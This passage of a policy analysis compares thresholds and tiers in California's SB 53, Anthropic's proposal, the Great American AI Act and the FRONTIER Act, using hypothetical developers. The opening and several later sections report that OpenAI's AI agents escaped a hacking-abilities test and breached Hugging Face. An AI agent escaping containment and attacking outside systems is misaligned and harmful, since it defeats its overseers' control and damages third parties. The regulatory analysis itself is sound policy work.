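The debate over the tiers reopened after OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents, which are models running in software that lets them plan and act on a computer, had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed.

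### Would a lower threshold have covered the breach?

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed how little compute most Claude models had used, says the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. He could be sure of this only if he knew how much compute OpenAI had used to train the models involved. ITHome's (IT之家) report on his post doesn't give that figure, and Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data.

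Even if the models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 might not have required a report, because it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Its rule on catastrophic harm would not have applied either, because no incident that the leading laboratories had disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts. Its rule on models that deceive their developers would have applied only if the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

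SB 53 therefore has two separate gaps. If California only lowered the compute threshold, developers would still not have to report an escape that injured nobody. If it only removed the injury condition, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still not have to report that the model had escaped.

### California's recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November 2026. Under SB 53, each large frontier developer writes its own safety framework. The agency wants the state to set minimum standards instead, license independent evaluators to check that developers meet them, and have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

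Accounts of the report differ on who would have to meet the standards. The press release from the Governor of California describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", along with independent testing during training, development and deployment. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin writes that the standards would bind every large frontier AI company. The news organization CalMatters reports that developers of "large AI systems" would have to show they can shut their models down.

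Under the press release's wording, a medium-compute developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to meet state safety standards for the first time. Under Wiblin's account and SB 53's current definitions, the standards would not apply to anyone below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue.

Wiblin's account is more plausible for the heaviest duties. He notes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading lab in depth, so California could hardly require the same audits of every AI company. But the report leaves legislators to write the law, and they could still apply lighter standards widely.

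Some of the other recommendations would affect smaller frontier developers without changing the tiers. SB 53's incident rules already apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Wiblin reports that the agency recommends requiring developers to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and cutting the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two. According to CalMatters, it also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

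Companies would also have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The reports would show officials how much compute goes into experiments, which a training threshold doesn't count. The state could cap the share used for AI-run research if it considered the risk unacceptable. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research carefully, or companies could avoid the cap by calling the work something else.

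Ziosi and 12 co-authors write in Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, published eight days before the state's report, that the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They see SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Developers outside the tiers don't have to supply any, so if dangerous abilities first appeared in a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, California might not learn about them from the reports it collects.

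### Anthropic's lower threshold for large companies

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. In June 2026, it proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to ITHome. Baker Botts reports that the proposal also has a size condition, which a developer meets if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion.

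The lower compute threshold is meant to cover capable models trained with relatively little compute, while the size condition exempts companies that can't afford heavy duties. Because a developer needs to meet only one of the two financial tests, a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells nothing would be covered.

Developer C from the earlier examples, with a model trained on 4 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue of $3 billion and AI spending of $1.2 billion, would go from no state duties to the full set. Companies like it would also find the rules harder to avoid, because staying below Anthropic's threshold instead of SB 53's would require using a tenth as much compute and accepting a much weaker model.

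A tenfold cut would only work for a while, though. By the efficiency estimates described earlier, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP could need only 10^25 seven months to about two years later. Lawmakers would then have to lower the threshold again or find another way to cover models with that capability.

Anthropic's proposal would not cover small companies with powerful models. Developer B has a model trained on 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but its revenue of $80 million and AI spending of $400 million are too low to meet either financial test. B could also lose its present duties, because Anthropic has turned its framework into a draft federal bill that would override (preempt) state laws on frontier AI. Unless the final bill had a lighter tier for smaller developers, B would no longer have to report a serious incident to anyone.

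### Would it sweep in start-ups?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argues that Anthropic's bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt start-ups. He accepts that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he questions whether 10^25 FLOP still marks the frontier.

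He has a point if we consider only the cost of compute. At the rates used earlier, the cost of a training run of 10^25 FLOP would fall from about $14 million to under $4 million in five years, an amount many start-ups could pay.

The size condition answers most of this objection. A start-up's $14 million training run is 1.4 percent of the $1 billion in Anthropic's research test. The condition comes from the June framework, but the bill probably keeps it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describing the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

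A start-up could still grow into the tier. One with $20 million in annual AI revenue that tripled every year would reach $540 million after three years. The condition is supposed to work this way, because by then the company could pay for an audit.

Sacks's argument is stronger for large software companies than for start-ups. As large companies add AI to ordinary products, more of their sales could count as AI revenue. A training run of 10^25 FLOP will also cost them almost nothing. A company that sells $5 billion of accounting software a year could end up with the same duties as OpenAI because it trained one mid-sized model. Lawmakers could prevent this by defining AI revenue narrowly, without raising the compute threshold.

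### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes it as the product of months of negotiation. Obernolte had been looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped persuade her.

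The draft largely followed the state definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that frontier developers would have had to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents to a federal centre for AI standards, and that large frontier developers would also have had to hire independent organizations to audit and assess them. The law firm McGuireWoods puts the revenue threshold for these extra duties at $500 million.

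However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft also had a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, which the state laws don't have. A laboratory with no revenue would have had no duties under the draft, even if it had raised billions of dollars and trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

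The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for a federal law as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy state laws such as SB 53 and then preempt the states. Companies would follow one set of rules across the country. But if Congress also copied the thresholds, the national law would use a compute threshold that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below, and California could no longer correct it alone.

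### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, days after the Hugging Face breach became public, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on one part of the draft. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls the original draft the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation. The new bill has three tiers instead of two, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before. The tests below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

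| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published risk framework; yearly independent audit; public registration |
| Very large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

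These financial tests cover much smaller companies than Anthropic's do. The revenue test of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, one-thirtieth of the revenue threshold Anthropic proposes. The spending test averages $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's. But a developer must meet both tests, whereas Anthropic's proposal would require only one.

If Developer B's revenue and spending have stayed the same for three years, it has earned $240 million and spent $1.2 billion in that time, so it would be a large frontier developer. It would need a risk framework and a yearly audit, which no state now requires of it. If its spending had instead grown from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million, the three-year total would be $700 million. At its latest rate of spending, B would then stay in the lowest tier for about another year.

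A laboratory with no product would no longer be completely exempt, because the lowest tier has no revenue test. But even if it had spent $5 billion, it wouldn't need a framework or an audit until its revenue passed $50 million. The loophole is therefore smaller but still open for these heavier duties, although the Canary Institute's post treats it as fixed. Congress could close it by applying those duties to developers that pass either a revenue or a spending threshold, as Anthropic proposes.

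Timing would also improve, because a developer would check its totals on the first day of every month instead of once a year. A laboratory that had the required revenue and began spending $100 million a month would enter the large tier after ten months, then have 90 days to publish its framework once the law was fully in effect. Because of the long window, however, a struggling company could remain in the tier for years after cutting its spending.

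None of these changes would cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Developer C could spend $1.2 billion a year on AI and still have no duties, because its largest model used 4 × 10^25. The bill would require developers to report any loss of control, even if it caused no injury or damage, but only for a frontier model. If the Hugging Face attackers ran on models below the threshold, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach under this bill either.

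### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years. The stated aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

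A power only to raise the threshold can't fully meet that aim. The official could release developers whose models were trained with 2 × 10^26 operations if those models turned out to be harmless, but if models trained with 5 × 10^25 became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law. The Canary Institute wants the official to be able to lower the compute threshold instead of raising it.

It is reasonable to object to giving an official that power. The government could extend the law to thousands of smaller companies without a vote in Congress, and a hostile administration could target a company it disliked. A minimum threshold of 10^25 FLOP would limit these risks and still let regulators respond to more efficient training.

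Anthropic's draft gives regulators even less discretion. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also preempt the main state laws, stronger rules would have to come from Congress. Cimino has said Anthropic will revise the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough".

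Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, in a reaction Mowshowitz includes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock also sees why a company might want to limit those powers if it didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Mowshowitz calls the draft unacceptable, though he had not yet read the full bill when he wrote that.

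### Definitions based on capability

McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. Maldonado, who argued that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis, has proposed a definition based on capabilities that a federal body would maintain. This definition could cover models from Developers C and D, or even a small distilled model, if they had dangerous abilities.

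But someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law applied to it. Developers who tested their own models would have a reason to look less hard for dangerous abilities. A government body would be more independent, but it can test only models it knows about, and developers below the compute threshold don't have to register. Regulators could wait for public test results, but by then anyone might have downloaded the weights.

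A test result would also come too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights, so a capability test would probably have to follow a compute filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, rather than replace it.

For example, suppose developers trained 100 models with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and five of them could give serious help with a cyberattack. A threshold of 10^26 would miss all five, while a threshold of 10^25 alone would apply the full duties to all 100. If models above the lower threshold were instead given a test that detected four in five dangerous models and wrongly flagged one in ten harmless ones, the full duties would apply to about 14 models, including four of the five dangerous ones. The developers of the other 86 would have to pay for the test but not for a permanent safety programme.

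One round of testing isn't enough for a model that the tiers miss, because users may later make it more capable by giving it better tools or more inference compute. Regulators would need the power to test it again.

A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines a separate "Frontier Capability Requirement" with six measures of scale. One is training compute above 10^26 operations, which a commission could adjust. The others are:

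- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI making up a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in AI research and development spending;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from products or services that use AI;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

A test based on the money a company has raised is a useful addition because it shows whether a young laboratory can afford safety work before it has sold anything. Safe Superintelligence would pass, having raised about $3 billion in its first year, about three times the threshold. The valuation test is less stable because a fall in investor confidence could lower a company's valuation without changing its models.

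### Baseline duties for every developer

Another approach is to give every developer a few light duties and add heavier ones for large companies or powerful models. The EU already does something like this with its tier for general-purpose models. In the US states, where duties begin only at 10^26 operations, baseline duties would reduce the incentive to stay just below the threshold.

Registration and incident reporting would be the most useful baseline duties and among the cheapest. A developer could register its name, owners, contact details and largest training run on a short form. It could also be required to report serious incidents, which would cost very little unless one occurred. Regulators would then know that Developers C and D exist and could ask questions if one of their models did unexpectedly well on a test.

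The FRONTIER Act's public registry would cover only large and very large frontier developers, so a company in the lowest tier would file reports but not register. The Canary Institute wants to extend the registry to every developer above 10^26 operations. That would add companies like B when their spending is too low for the large tier, but it still wouldn't identify C or D.

Opponents can fairly object that "every developer" has no clear limit. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many who do are students or hobbyists who have fine-tuned someone else's work. A duty to register each of these models would produce a list too long for anyone to check. Starting the duty at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP of a developer's own training compute would keep the list manageable but leave out most distilled models.

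Independent testing for every developer would be much harder. If an in-depth evaluation takes four specialists three months, or one person-year, testing the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of those above 10^25 FLOP would take 33 person-years. With a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, testing the 324 models Epoch AI knew of would take 324 person-years, not counting updated versions. California has recently passed laws on licensing independent evaluators and registering AI auditors, but training enough of them will take time.

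Evaluators could also become less independent if demand grew too quickly. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, CalMatters reports. The state's report suggests that officials could assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Assigning them would matter most for small developers, because a new auditing firm might depend on one or two of them for most of its income.

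### How the middle developers would fare

The table applies the main proposals to Developers B, C and D, whose revenue and spending stay constant for three years. D has revenue of $80 million, spends $100 million a year on AI, and has a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Developer B (2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Developer C (4 × 10^25 FLOP) | Developer D (4 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws from 2027 | Light duties | No duties | No duties |
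| California standards for all AI companies | Must meet them | Must meet them | Must meet them |
| California standards for large frontier developers, as now defined | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's June framework | No duties | Full duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework and yearly audit | No duties | No duties |
| Capability test for models above 10^25 FLOP | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

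Anthropic's framework would cover C but not B, and the FRONTIER Act would cover B but not C. Congress could combine them by using Anthropic's compute threshold with the FRONTIER Act's tiers. B and C would then both need a framework and an audit. D has spent only $300 million over three years, so it would have to provide transparency and incident reports.

This combination would match each company's duties fairly well to what it can afford, but less well to risk, because C and D have used the same amount of compute and might have equally capable models. D would not have to test its model for dangerous abilities unless lawmakers added a capability test. A short test for every model above 10^25 FLOP, with the government paying for small developers, would address that without requiring D to run a full safety programme.

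The number of covered companies would probably grow quickly as more models passed 10^25 FLOP. Most of the newly covered companies would probably have only the light duties, but the Commerce Department would still need staff to read their reports.

### When could the rules change?

California could act before Congress. Its legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin describes two ways for a new law to take effect before January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

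In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft were among several competing proposals in autumn 2026. Wiblin has heard from people in Washington that preemption is unlikely to pass before the new Congress takes office, and expects it to be difficult afterwards. He supports California's plan, so he may be optimistic about its chances. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has just won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

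A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could still undo any changes California makes. It would preempt state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53. The Canary Institute points out that the bill doesn't tie this preemption to the federal duties that would replace the state ones. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules but left the preemption in place, developers of every size could have no transparency duties under state or federal law.
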